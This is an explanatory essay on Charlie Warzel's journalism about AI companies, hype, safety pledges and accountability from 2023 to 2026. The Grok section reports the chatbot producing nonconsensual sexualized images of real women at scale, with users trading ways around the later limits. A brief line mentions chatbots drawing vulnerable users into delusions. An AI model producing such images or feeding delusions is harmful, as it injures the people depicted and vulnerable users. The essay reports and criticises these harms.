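# Charlie Warzel on AI safety, risk and accountability, and what his critics say

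## Who is Charlie Warzel, and how has his view of AI changed since 2023?

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who covers technology and the internet as a staff writer at The Atlantic. He writes the magazine's newsletter *Galaxy Brain*, which Lawfare's biography of him says covers "technology, media, and big ideas", and since late 2025 he has hosted a weekly podcast of the same name. Earlier he reported on technology for BuzzFeed News and wrote for the opinion section of The New York Times. He writes about AI as a critic for general readers, drawing mostly on what the industry's leaders say in public and how its products affect users.

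His years of covering online platforms explain a good deal of this. The podcast's page, The Atlantic's *Galaxy Brain* (2025), opens with the claim that the internet "has warped public life". In spring 2026 the podcast ran episodes on AI influencers and AI in the office, along with one in which Jason Goldman, an early Twitter executive, reviewed that company's mistakes, including how little it had invested in trust and safety. Warzel himself drew the parallel with AI in a February 2026 episode, Galaxy Brain's *The AI-Panic Cycle* (2026). He recalled that people had accepted Mark Zuckerberg's idea that connecting everyone is a universal good, and had understood only later what they gave up for it. Joining Facebook had not felt crazy. He thought a real backlash was possible with AI, because people might feel its effects on their own work and resent having it pushed on them.

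Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Such chatbots run on large language models, which their makers first train to predict text. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. They often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that people hope for or fear, with the full range of human mental abilities, though definitions differ.

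Warzel mostly wants accountability, meaning that identifiable people and companies must answer for what their AI products do and face consequences. He fits neither of the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist", which people arguing about AI's future have given each other. "Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks AI may well cause catastrophe. The worst case, called existential risk, is that AI kills humanity or permanently removes people's control over their future. An accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible and regards most restraint as harmful.

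### Curiosity in 2023

Warzel's early writing on generative AI is friendlier than his later reputation would suggest. In February 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that ran on ChatGPT. That same week, Warzel (2023) wrote about prompting, the skill of wording a request so that a model returns what the user wants, in *The Most Important Job Skill of This Century*. He asked what the world would look like if the "AI evangelists" turned out to be right. One answer was that talking well to machines would become a vital skill.

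Most of the essay is about how that skill works. A bare request for a book report on *Animal Farm* gets a forgettable and possibly inaccurate result, but the result is much more convincing if the request sets the level and style and points the model to George Orwell's essay "Why I Write". Warzel had tried the image generator Midjourney with his eight-year-old nephew, who wanted a flea surfing a tsunami while fighting a giant wasp. The first flea was not cartoonish enough, and after some changes to the prompt the picture was too realistic and frightened the boy. Neither had the vocabulary to get the picture the nephew imagined. Warzel also interviewed people who had the vocabulary for prompting. A Spanish seller on PromptBase, a marketplace for prompts, had earned a little over 800 euros in about five months. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had his students teach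 ChatGPT a concept by correcting its essays.

Warzel's doubts take up only a few sentences. He reported that ChatGPT was good at bluffing when it lacked an answer, and he found it "difficult to know how much to believe the hype". He also relayed Mollick's suggestion that prompting might be a stopgap until the models needed less guidance. Despite the headline, he did not discuss anyone losing a job. He did not discuss catastrophe either. The piece also ran under a more cautious title, "Talking to AI Might Be the Most Important Skill of This Century", whose "might" suits the text better. meanlaura used that title when recommending the piece to librarians in *Are librarians the next prompt engineers?*

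Some unease appeared in Warzel's work a month later, after OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14. Fortune (2023) gave that date in an article about a public warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two technology critics, who thought that AI released irresponsibly threatened the "foundations of our society". Warzel's own essay on the launch was headlined "What Have Humans Just Unleashed?" On March 21 he joined his Atlantic colleague Derek Thompson's podcast to discuss the new model's uses, its effect on work and why some people feared an apocalypse. Thompson (2023) published an excerpt in *The AI Revolution Could Be Bigger and Weirder Than We Can Imagine*. These titles sound more alarmed than anything Warzel had written in February, but they are thin evidence that he had changed his mind, because editors often write headlines and a podcast guest follows the host's questions. At this stage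 he seems to have found the tools odd and interesting without having decided how much of the talk about them to believe.

### "AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event"

By August 2025 Warzel sounded very different. In between, he had reported with a colleague on the 2023 fight for control of OpenAI, and in 2024 he had called AI a technology of faith. *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (Warzel, 2025) is a long essay that brings his misgivings together, and it is still the fullest statement of his position in this period.

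Warzel starts with a video in which Jim Acosta, a former CNN anchor, interviews an AI likeness of Joaquin Oliver, a teenager who died in the 2018 mass shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Oliver's parents had cooperated fully in building the chatbot, which was meant to campaign for gun control, and its makers had modeled its voice and dialogue on his writing and on home videos. Warzel found that it talked like a press release and that its voice sometimes rose to a digital shriek. He was disgusted with Acosta and angry with the companies that sell the technology. He was much less sure about the parents. Oliver's mother spent hours with the bot because she loved hearing it say "I love you, Mommy" in her son's voice, and Warzel did not think he could judge that.

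His subject is the mixture of shock, confusion and ambivalence that he calls the defining emotion of the generative-AI era. The "delusion" of the title refers to this mixture at least as much as to any false belief about the technology. He says fairly plainly that AI does a lot, though a reader who sees only the headline could easily think otherwise. He writes that the models are, by most accounts, helpful coding tools, and that they can summarize a complicated document well. Their spread has already changed the economy and the internet, in his view largely for the worse, with synthetic text and video everywhere and people getting used to taking one answer from a chatbot.

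Warzel next turned to how executives talk about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that it could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce had suggested that AI was doing up to 50 percent of his company's work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written in a June blog post that "we are past the event horizon" on the way to superintelligence, but also that the 2030s might not be very different in the most important ways. Altman then guessed on the comedian Theo Von's podcast that data centers would eventually cover much of the world, unless people put them in space, perhaps in a sphere around the solar system. Warzel responded, "This isn't a business plan; it's an idle daydream." He wondered what someone listening in the car on the way to the grocery store was supposed to make of it.

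Warzel also objects that the daydreams were driving investment. He cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that seven large technology companies had spent more than $100 billion on capital projects in recent months, enough to work as a kind of private stimulus program for the American economy. If the bet failed, it would hurt even people who had never believed in it. Meanwhile, anyone who took the rhetoric at face value had reason to panic about their career or stop caring about politics, since the world was supposedly about to change beyond recognition. Warzel called this effect "psychosis-as-a-service".

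Warzel drew his evidence about the technology itself from GPT-5, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Altman had promised Ph.D.-level expertise on any subject. Early users found invented facts, simple arithmetic mistakes and failures of basic reasoning, and some who had grown attached to earlier versions were angry or even bereft. Altman emphasized how pleasant the product was to use. Warzel concluded that GPT-5 "seems like an admission that superintelligence is still just a concept". That is a lot to infer from one launch. He himself describes the errors as anecdotal, and a company may stress usability because it has hundreds of millions of ordinary customers, whatever its researchers expect to build next.

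He then made the essay's boldest technical claim, which was also the one that later developments could most easily disprove. He wrote that the models do not think but predict and arrange tokens, the small pieces of text they work with, and that there was "little compelling evidence" that they would evolve further without "some kind of quantum research leap". He offered little support for this apart from the reception of GPT-5, and did not discuss the methods the labs were using to improve their models or the measurements researchers use to track progress.

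The claim is part of Warzel's "good enough" scenario, in which generative AI stays useful to many people without being revolutionary, and is neither a god in the machine nor a fraud. He argues that society would still suffer all the harm, as schools would lose their purpose and a generation would learn to ask a chatbot instead of thinking, without the promised cancer cures to make up for it. The real doomer scenario, he suggests, might be that people pollute the internet and the planet, load the economy with risk and hand over large parts of their minds to a technology that "never comes close to delivering on its grandest promises". "Good enough has been keeping me up at night," he wrote. What scared him most was that this was the only scenario that didn't sound all that insane.

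The scenario combines two claims. The first is a forecast that the models will level off. The second is that AI is already doing harm, which nobody deals with while everybody argues over a future the industry has described for them. Warzel thinks it is a mistake to hold the discussion on the industry's terms at all. The second claim doesn't depend on the forecast, because a chatbot that pulls a vulnerable user into a delusion does the same harm however good later models become. But the forecast does matter to his sense of tragedy, because if the industry's grand promises came true, there would be benefits to weigh against the harm.

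Other critics quickly counted him as an ally. Four days after the essay appeared, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025) listed the phrase "mass delusion event" among headlines suggesting that opinion was turning toward skepticism. His view of the industry fit that list, but he had conceded more about the usefulness of its products than his inclusion would suggest.

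### Coding agents and the concession of February 2026

Six months later Warzel conceded more. In a monologue opening the episode of February 20, 2026, he called that winter the "first paradigm shift in the AI world since the chatbots". The episode was prompted by a wave of alarm among AI insiders, and his guest was Anil Dash, a programmer and entrepreneur with more than 25 years in the technology business.

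The reason was the arrival of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one, while an agent gets access to a computer or a program and carries out a list of tasks, such as clearing an inbox or paying a bill. Warzel said that agents could automate many aspects of white-collar work and often did such jobs "quite well". He thought they were far from perfect but still a real step forward.

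Warzel, who described himself as a "total boob" with computers, also told Dash that he had installed Claude Code and used it to update his blog. He liked that he no longer had to treat a language model as an imitation therapist and could tell it, "computer, be computer". Three years earlier, he had written about people who studied lighting terms and camera lenses to get a picture out of Midjourney. Now he could get a working change to a website by asking in plain English, which suggests that Mollick was at least partly right to call prompting a stopgap.

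Warzel was still critical of the people announcing a revolution. Ten days earlier, the AI executive Matt Shumer had published a long post on X, "Something Big Is Happening", which compared the moment to February 2020, just before the Covid shutdowns. The post drew more than 83 million views in six days, by X's count. Warzel said that Shumer was "talking his book", meaning that he was promoting something he had a stake in, and that presenting one's product as important enough to be dangerous was "just good marketing". In the same monologue, he acknowledged that the post tapped into reasonable fears. He said that nobody has to believe in AGI to imagine companies adopting these tools in short-sighted ways that hurt workers. He was also puzzled that people at the AI labs became frightened whenever the technology moved toward what they said they were building.

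That last question is less telling than he seems to have thought. People can work toward something and still be alarmed when it arrives early or before anyone has made it safe. A researcher who joined a lab because of such worries would react this way.

In the episode, Dash said that language models spare programmers the drudgery but take the creative part away from writers and artists. He also argued that companies use the tools to control labor. In *Talking through the tech reckoning*, his account of the conversation, Dash (2026) recommends many small, independent and accountable models in place of the big commercial ones. Warzel liked the idea but doubted that it could happen. He said that, with the money going into the large companies, he got "so pessimistic about it".

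### What changed, and what did not

The clearest sign of change came in May 2026, when Warzel again described what kept him up at night, on *Galaxy Brain* (2026) with Chris Hayes, a television host who had just made a podcast series about AI. He worried about the unprecedented investment in AI rather than human extinction or the "paper-clip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal until it has used up everything, including people. Investors expected returns to match, and they would get them only if the technology "works really well". In that case, he thought, a great many people would probably lose their place in the economy, and no one had a way to deal with that in the short term.

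In August 2025 Warzel was losing sleep because AI might never get much better, but by May 2026 his worry was that it might. He was concerned about what would follow if AI succeeded, and did not predict that its investors would be paid. Hayes raised the other possibility, that a bubble bursts and hurts people who had nothing to do with AI, a danger Warzel had called a "ticking time bomb" in 2025. Warzel had already quoted Amodei's warning about lost jobs in the August essay, but there he treated the effect on employment as an open question and wrote mostly about the anxiety. By May he was treating large-scale job displacement as a possible result of AI's success.

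His estimate of the technology had therefore risen, though by less than the phrase "paradigm shift" implies. He had already called the models good at coding in 2025. In 2026 he added that agents could finish jobs on their own and that this mattered well beyond programming. He still thought the gains were uneven, and he borrowed the researchers' term "jagged frontier" for the way AI can be very good at one task and very bad at another. He also had not accepted the idea of a machine mind. He told Hayes he took comfort in the thought that training cannot give a model what a body gets from walking around in the world. Hayes answered that this limit might be temporary, since engineers could put a model into a robot with sensors, and that skeptics kept changing the standard AI had to meet. Warzel did not dispute this and went on to say how inspiring he found the new research on consciousness.

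His tone cooled as well. The 2025 essay is full of phrases like "I feel like I'm losing my mind", while both 2026 episodes begin with an offer to help listeners "calibrate" their feelings. Some of that is because he was hosting a guest rather than writing an essay. But he had also widened his diagnosis, from a psychosis the industry sold to others in 2025 to a theory in 2026 that "we all have AI psychosis". He included the boss who accepts only summaries that have gone through a chatbot, the programmer high on productivity, and the skeptic who refuses to listen and waits for it all to pass.

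On most other matters, the record shows that Warzel has changed his emphasis but not his beliefs. In February 2023 he did not know how much of the AI hype to believe, and in February 2026 he was still checking who stood to gain from it. Existential risk has never been his main concern. In both 2025 and 2026 he set it aside for something he found more believable, without arguing that it was unlikely. His one real revision is to his August 2025 claim that there was little sign of the models improving much further.

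The complaint he repeats most is that nobody asked the public. In the Acosta essay, he describes a future "shruggingly accepted" by people who seem resigned to it. Opening the Hayes episode, he spoke of a feeling that too much is happening, too fast, and "without most people's say". He wrote a 2026 essay about the same feeling, "The Feeling of Control Slipping Away", and discussed it on a podcast. Crooked Media's page for the podcast, *What Is A Human For?*, sums up the subject as a "crisis of agency".

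## Why does he distrust what AI companies say about safety and the future?

Warzel's complaint that nobody asked the public comes with another, about what the companies offer the public instead, which is mostly descriptions of the future. He has never laid this argument out step by step. Pieced together from his work between 2023 and 2026, it goes roughly like this:

1. The most important claims AI companies make are about what their technology will become, and nobody can check those claims today.
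2. The companies use these claims to excuse the faults of current products, which the next models will supposedly fix.
3. The claims also bring in money, and they make people defer to whoever seems to be building something so important.
4. So the companies are asking for trust where they ought to be giving evidence.

The conclusion concerns what the companies owe the public now, so it could hold even if their forecasts came true.

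### The board that could fire the boss

OpenAI had made one promise about safety that people could test, because it was written into the company's structure. The founders set OpenAI up as a nonprofit because they believed the profit motive should not steer AI development. But the kind of AI they chose to build cost more than a nonprofit could raise. They created a for-profit company under the nonprofit, capped what investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge of both, with the power, in principle, to halt development.

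On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. The fight lasted four days, by The Free Press's count, and ended with Altman back in his job and all but one of the old directors gone.

Warzel and Karen Hao, a journalist who was writing a book about OpenAI, published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" on November 19, while the outcome was still open. They had interviewed ten current and former employees, and they traced the conflict to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier, which "sent OpenAI in polar-opposite directions", a line the Columbia Journalism Review picked out. Hao explained the split to Justin Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI*. Employees who wanted to sell products saw a hit and wanted more like it. Those who feared existential risk saw 100 million people using the tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and took this as proof that the company should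 slow down.

The leadership divided along the same line. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pushed for more commercialization. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, grew more confident that AGI would arrive soon as he watched the models improve, according to a passage of the article that appears in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. This confidence made him more concerned with preventing AGI's dangers.

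Some of the conflict was about ordinary working conditions. The release of GPT-4 frustrated the alignment team, whose job included getting models to follow instructions and avoid producing toxic or false text. Many of its members thought they had not done enough safety work for such a fast launch. The trust-and-safety staff, which dealt with abuse of the products, was already small, and managers moved some of them to a new problem. Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain. These details are more useful than the philosophical quarrel because they describe what happened to safety work when demand for the product took off.

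They do not explain why the board acted. Hao told Hendrix three days later that nobody outside knew why. In 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and colleagues had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents about Altman. According to Tech Brew's summary of the report, one of Sutskever's memos began with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behavior, and the first item was "Lying". So the board may have worried at least as much about whether it could believe Altman as about how fast he was moving.

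Warzel had posted a guess about the board's thinking on Threads by the day after the firing. The blog note *My precious* (2023) reproduces the post in full. Citing "some internal convos", he suggested that people "laser focused on the doomer elements of AI" might also be people who had not fully thought through "the more human/money elements" of what they were doing. The directors had fired the best-known figure in generative AI and angered a company that had invested $10 billion. Warzel hedged with "might", but his guess held up well as a forecast of the board's prospects, since the directors lost within days. It is less convincing as an account of their motives, given what came out later about Sutskever's memos. Warzel also took for granted that the people worried about catastrophe meant what they said, and questioned their judgment instead.

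After Altman's return, Warzel wrote a second piece, "The Money Always Wins". He called the outcome "the triumph of a Bay Area operator and dealmaker over OpenAI's charter", the document that is supposed to put the good of humanity above profit. He attributed this to leverage. Much of Microsoft's investment was reportedly in computing power rather than cash, and Microsoft used that to reopen negotiations. It also offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own. If OpenAI survived, Microsoft would keep its access to the company's data and intellectual property, and if OpenAI fell apart, Microsoft could absorb it. Altman would either be back in charge or have Microsoft's full backing for his work. The board had the formal power to remove him, but Microsoft owned the computers and nearly all the employees seemed ready at one point to follow him out.

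That account of the week is convincing, but one case is weak evidence for "always." OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 is a second case. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the new plan abolished the profit caps, which might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars. But announcements by state attorneys general showed that the plan also contained some "modest but meaningful" governance protections. Financial interests mostly prevailed again, though public officials with legal powers may have saved some protections that a board of directors could not.

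Hao drew a broader lesson from the crisis, telling Hendrix that more than 99.99 percent of the world had "zero say" in it. Warzel was saying something similar on his podcast in 2026.

### A health coach that did not exist yet

Warzel makes his argument most fully in *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith*, an essay he published in July 2024. Altman and Arianna Huffington, the media and wellness entrepreneur, had just announced a company called Thrive AI Health in an op-ed for Time. The company would build a "hyper-personalized AI health coach" that used people's medical and biometric data to nudge them toward better habits, such as replacing a third afternoon soda with water and lemon. They compared the effort to the New Deal and called the company "critical infrastructure" for a remade health-care system.

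Warzel says he normally doesn't write about vaporware (products that exist only as concepts), but he wanted to hear the two explain themselves. His most basic question was what the product would look like, and neither could tell him whether it would be an app, a chatbot or a voice assistant. Huffington said it would be "available through every possible mode", perhaps at work through Microsoft Teams or Slack.

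He also doubted that many people would tell a chatbot their most intimate medical details. Altman replied that he and others in the field had been "positively surprised" by how willing people were to share them. This did not reassure Warzel, because insurers and data brokers would want the records. Huffington had brought up the workplace, so he asked what would protect employees if a company stored the data carelessly or used it against them. Altman answered, "Maybe society will decide there's some version of AI privilege," similar to doctor-patient confidentiality.

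The founders said language models had become much better at avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements made with full confidence. They thought a coach that stuck to habits, avoided diagnoses and learned from peer-reviewed research would give good recommendations. Warzel thought it could still make things up.

At the end, Warzel asked Huffington and Altman why people should trust them. Huffington said the coach would be personal enough to meet needs that the health system does not. Altman said people want technology to make them healthier. Both answers explain why someone might want the product, but not why they should trust the people selling it. Warzel did not press the point in the essay. He wrote that both answers "sounded earnest enough to my ear, but each requires certain beliefs".

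From this, Warzel argues more generally that people always measure AI against AGI, which does not exist yet, and that this makes it hard to judge current products. Companies had spent two years dismissing invented facts, stilted prose and images of people with too many teeth as kinks that they would work out. He paraphrases their attitude as "Judge us not by what you see, but by what we imagine." He thinks people need faith to imagine something better, but that blind faith gives "those who stand to profit an enormous amount of leverage" and lets an industry change the standard whenever someone tries to evaluate it.

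Warzel opens the essay by writing that in the grandest conversations about AI "everyone is making things up" most of the time, but he immediately adds that he does not mean leaders are lying, a concession readers can easily miss behind the title. He means that they are describing a theoretical future, so there are no facts yet to get right or wrong. He also acknowledges his own bias, wondering whether he is "reflexively dismissing an earnest attempt" to do good with the technology, and allows that the health coach could become anything from a catastrophic data breach to AI's first truly great app.

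The part of Warzel's argument about excuses is weaker than it looked in 2024. "The models will get better" may be an excuse, but it is also a forecast that people can now check, and it did fairly well even by his own account. He granted in the essay that many early faults had already shrunk, and he conceded more once coding agents arrived.

His question about employers is much harder to dismiss, because improving the model would not resolve it. Laws and contracts determine whether a boss may look at a diabetic employee's chat records. In his reply, Altman referred to a legal protection that did not exist and left it to society to create. In this case, the company was offering a hope about the future instead of a safeguard, before it even had a product.

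### Scarlett Johansson's voice

Two months earlier, in *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, Warzel (2024) had looked at how a grand future can serve as a reason to ignore people's present objections. OpenAI had just shown a voice assistant called Sky, which many listeners thought sounded like Scarlett Johansson, the actor who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. According to Johansson's side, Altman had asked to license her voice nine months before and she had declined. He had contacted her team again two days before the launch. On launch day he posted one word, "Her". Altman denied any imitation. In a statement carried by Fortune (2024), he said that OpenAI had cast Sky's actor "before any outreach" to Johansson, and apologized for not communicating better.

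Warzel saw the dispute as a small example of how the industry treats everyone whose work it uses. Developers had trained their models on material from the internet, generally without the consent of the people who made it. He took the companies' evasions to imply that a future superintelligence is too important for "prosaic concerns such as copyright and attribution". He called this a philosophy of manifest destiny, after the nineteenth-century belief that the United States was bound to expand across the continent. A tech executive told him that licensing deals between AI companies and publishers resembled a hostage situation, because the publishers expected the companies to take the material anyway.

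He found the same attitude in a video from the previous fall, in which OpenAI employees took questions from a group of effective altruists in the Netherlands. Jeff Wu, an engineer, admitted that it was "kind of deeply unfair" that a small group could build AI and take everyone's jobs away. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo added that AGI would create enough wealth to make everyone very rich if people shared it at all evenly. Warzel called this logic "cold, rationalist, and paternalistic" and took Wu to mean that people can't stop AI, so they should get on board. That is a little unfair to Wu. He did joke about joining OpenAI to get one of the last jobs, but he first suggested raising awareness and getting governments to care, which is close to what Warzel wants.

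The central example soon looked weaker too. Within days The Washington Post examined records of the casting, in a story that Slashdot's *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show* contrasted with Warzel's article. The actress behind Sky had got the job in June 2023, months before Altman first contacted Johansson. This supports Altman on the order of events, but it doesn't explain why he went back to Johansson just before the launch or why he posted the name of the film. Warzel had reported the denial and written that the accusations would confirm his suspicions "if true". But the new facts left the case too unclear to support the headline's claim that OpenAI had given away "the entire game". The training data is better support for his argument about consent, because it doesn't require guessing what Altman was thinking.

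Warzel nevertheless saw the episode as part of a pattern. Later that week, the host of NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024) introduced him as a guest who thought it was just a sign of things to come.

### Believers on both sides

The companies' stories about the future are useful to them, but Warzel mostly resists concluding that they made the stories up for that reason. He opened the February 27, 2026 episode of Galaxy Brain, *What Do the People Building AI Believe?*, by comparing the AI boom with earlier ones in Silicon Valley. He said the hype could "feel incredibly delusional", but that there was also "a very real, almost religious devotion" among people who felt they were building God.

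His guest was Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco who covers the culture of the AI industry and used to work at Substack. She said many doomers had gone into AI research because they feared a superhuman machine and wanted to understand it in time to stop it. They now disagree over whether it is moral to work at an AI lab. Some think careful people should be the ones to build the machine, while others think any work on it makes matters worse. She said the accelerationists emerged among venture capitalists who could not see why anyone would want to regulate such an incredible technology. Warzel summed up their outlook as "let it rip", with the added aim of beating China. He did not suggest to Sun that either camp was pretending.

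He doubted that either had the future right. After years of covering technology, he said, he had noticed that visions of the future are "always way too sexy and way too logical". About ten years earlier, people had predicted an information apocalypse in which nobody would know what was real. He thought this had basically come true, but living through it did not feel like the catastrophe they had described. The remark is awkward for anyone citing Warzel against the doomers, because on his account the alarming prediction was basically correct and people got used to the result.

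When Sun said that she found precise timelines for AGI a distraction, Warzel agreed and said that arguing about the date was to some extent "buying into the narrative coming out of these companies", though he wasn't sure he would call it marketing. He then asked Sun about an argument by the writer and technologist Robin Sloan, who thinks critics should accept that AGI is already here, in the sense that one artificial system can do a great many things with reasonable competence. Warzel did not say outright that he agreed, but the argument would suit his purposes, because people could examine an AGI they already have and would not need to take its arrival on trust.

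### What he is accusing them of

A critic of what AI companies say about the dangers and promise of AI might mean that the speakers don't believe it, that nobody can verify it, or that it benefits them. People often treat these as one accusation, but each needs different evidence, and none shows that a claim is false.

Warzel does not generally accuse AI leaders of insincerity. His writing, from the Threads post about people fixated on doom to the monologue about building God, suggests that they believe what they say. He is harsher about particular conduct. In the Johansson essay, he wrote that AI companies are evasive about where their training data came from, and he called Altman's one-word post "reasonably damning". Those accusations concern things the companies already know and would rather not discuss, not whether anybody truly expects superintelligence.

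Warzel's most consistent charge is that AI companies' big claims can't be verified. His essay on faith depends on this charge, and he returned to it in his long essay of August 2025 with a sarcastic "Keep the faith".

He also says that such talk serves the speaker, as he did in his February 2026 remark about marketing. He usually describes this effect without saying whether it is intended. Hendrix went further in 2023, arguing that speculation about safety fears behind Altman's firing was a marketing boost for OpenAI because it made the products seem "both powerful and fearsome". Warzel took almost the opposite view that month. He thought the people who feared AI had blundered into a fight with financial interests.

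His case has a gap on safety. Most of his evidence is about promised benefits, such as better health or shared wealth, and he tends to treat warnings the same way. But someone with access can already check much of what a company says about safety. OpenAI announced in 2023 that a team working on the control of superintelligent AI would get 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. Tech Brew, citing The New Yorker, reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, and that OpenAI later dissolved it. A company representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety.

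This is better evidence for Warzel's conclusion than anything in the interview about the health coach. It concerns a specific numerical pledge, and the company could have published the figures at any time. It also makes his demand for evidence more specific than his essays often do. A lab cannot prove today that a future system will be safe, but it can show how much it spends on safety research and who has the power to stop a release.

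Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the warnings became much louder in September 2026. Warzel's published view of them is unknown. His February remarks on Matt Shumer's post are a poor guide to it, because the September warnings came from inside the labs. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing ahead at all costs "absurd".

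## Which harms worry him most, and whom does he want held to account?

Warzel has said most in his own voice about two harms: Grok's sexualized pictures of real people, and the feeling that people are losing control over their work and culture. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, was making the pictures in public without the subjects' consent. This harm was already happening, so Warzel's case did not depend on anyone's forecast, and he has rarely sounded angrier. The loss of control, which he turned to in May, is a much vaguer harm. It touches nearly everyone and has no obvious culprit, and his idea of accountability fits it far less well than it fits Grok. His podcast has covered other harms too, and The Atlantic lists episodes on chatbot users' delusions, in December 2025, and on AI in war, in March 2026.

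### Two weeks of Grok

xAI released Grok's image generator in December 2024, only to subscribers on X's Premium+ plan, according to Dawn's *From guardrails to gaslighting*. Reports of sexualized deepfakes followed in mid-2025, and around Christmas the problem got much worse. A user on X could tell Grok to put a woman in a bikini and get the altered photo back in a public reply. On January 1 people did this to a New Year's Eve photo of the musician Julie Yukari. DiResta and Szóka (2026) wrote in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that the results were far more explicit than what the average accessible AI model would produce.

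Estimates of the scale vary with what people counted. Reuters found 102 public requests for bikini edits in ten minutes, or about 600 an hour, in a review that Dawn dates to January 3. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that industry watchdogs put the peak at thousands of undressings an hour in Grok's public answers alone. Silverman (2026), in *How Elon Musk Turned Grok Into a Pedo Chatbot*, cites one researcher's figure of more than 6,600 sexualized images an hour. At that rate Grok would have made a million in under a week, which is consistent with the estimates in the millions that The New York Times (2026) was reporting by January 22.

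X restricted Grok in steps, which Warzel described in an interview for PBS's *When AI Harassment Goes Mainstream* (2026). It disabled the public requests to Grok, then made image generation a paid feature. Warzel found the second step disturbing because the company was in effect charging for nonconsensual pornography. After several more days of outrage, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for paying users. By January 21, Warzel thought X had dealt with the problem "for now", after about two weeks, but he was still finding forums where people traded ways around the new limits.

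Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. Authorities in Britain, India and the European Union said they were looking into X, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. In Washington, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was promoting a partnership to use Grok in the military, while the State Department appeared to threaten Britain over its inquiry. Investors did not seem deterred. xAI announced on January 6 that it had raised $20 billion (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*).

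### The "crisis of impunity"

Warzel and his colleague Matteo Wong wrote about the scandal in The Atlantic under the headline "Elon Musk Cannot Get Away With This". Warzel also discussed it in two podcast monologues. In the second, which opens Galaxy Brain's *The Internet Was Built to Objectify Women* (2026), he said he was still "truly incandescently mad".

He was angry at how X had behaved, not just at people abusing a product. In Offline with Jon Favreau's *Can Truth Survive the Trump Era?* (2026), he said he had covered such problems for about 15 years and had a lot of patience with platforms, because moderating them is like playing whack-a-mole. Apps for undressing people in photos had existed for some time, but mostly in places a person had to go looking for. X had brought the practice onto a network that politicians, celebrities and brands use, and had turned it into a game. By his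 account, it was then slow to act for ten days and barely answered anyone who asked why.

Warzel uses "crisis of impunity" to mean that powerful people no longer expect consequences. He thinks Donald Trump has set the standard in his second term, and that executives and politicians have learned from him that they can refuse to apologize and wait for the next outrage to draw attention away. In the monologue he added other causes, including speculation in cryptocurrency and meme stocks, and a fortune so large that Musk need not fear losing money. This is a broad theory to base on one scandal. X's silence might also have had a more ordinary explanation, such as lawyers telling everyone to keep quiet while several governments investigated. Warzel partly admits this when he says "I can't know what is in the heart of these CEOs", but he then says he is confident that they hoped people would move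 on.

Warzel first holds Musk and the people who run X and xAI responsible. When the PBS interviewer asked about Grok's move into the Pentagon, he said he worried about the people who had chosen its guardrails and hidden instructions and had chosen to make it racy. He did not think of Grok itself as a bully or a deviant. He wanted X's head of product to "own this" in public, and had emailed the executive's personal address to ask "how are you sleeping at night?" He thought the executive had just forwarded the message to the head of communications, who did not reply either.

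Musk had said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, and that if adversarial hacking ever got something past the chatbot, the company would fix the bug immediately. Warzel countered that Wong had told him of investigators who found Grok images on the dark web that met the standard for child sexual abuse material. He also argued that people try to break every technology that becomes prominent, so its owner should expect such attempts. He thinks a company that puts a product in front of millions of people has to employ teams to protect them. This seems to me his strongest point about the affair, because it would apply to any AI company, regardless of what he thinks of Musk.

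Warzel also thought the companies with leverage over Musk should all have demanded that he answer for the deepfakes. He and Wong contacted well over a dozen investors in X and xAI. Nearly all ignored them, and one replied that it didn't use the tool. Nvidia, Google, Apple, Oracle and AMD, which supply xAI with infrastructure, kept quiet too, according to *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem*. Warzel singled out Apple and Google because their app stores carry X and have rules that it appeared to break.

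He turned out to be partly wrong about Apple. In a January 30 letter, Apple told three senators that it had found X and Grok in violation of its guidelines, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that Apple had asked for a plan to moderate content, rejected xAI's first fix and warned that it would remove Grok unless xAI did more. Apple later approved an improved version. Warzel could not have known this in January, because it became public only in April, after NBC News had obtained the letter.

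The letter weakens his inference from Apple's silence, since Apple was doing roughly what he wanted while saying nothing. It also supports him on another point, because 9to5Mac reported that Apple contacted the two teams after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, so the press helped bring about the fix. But Apple settled the matter privately, and nobody had to explain to the women in the pictures why it had happened.

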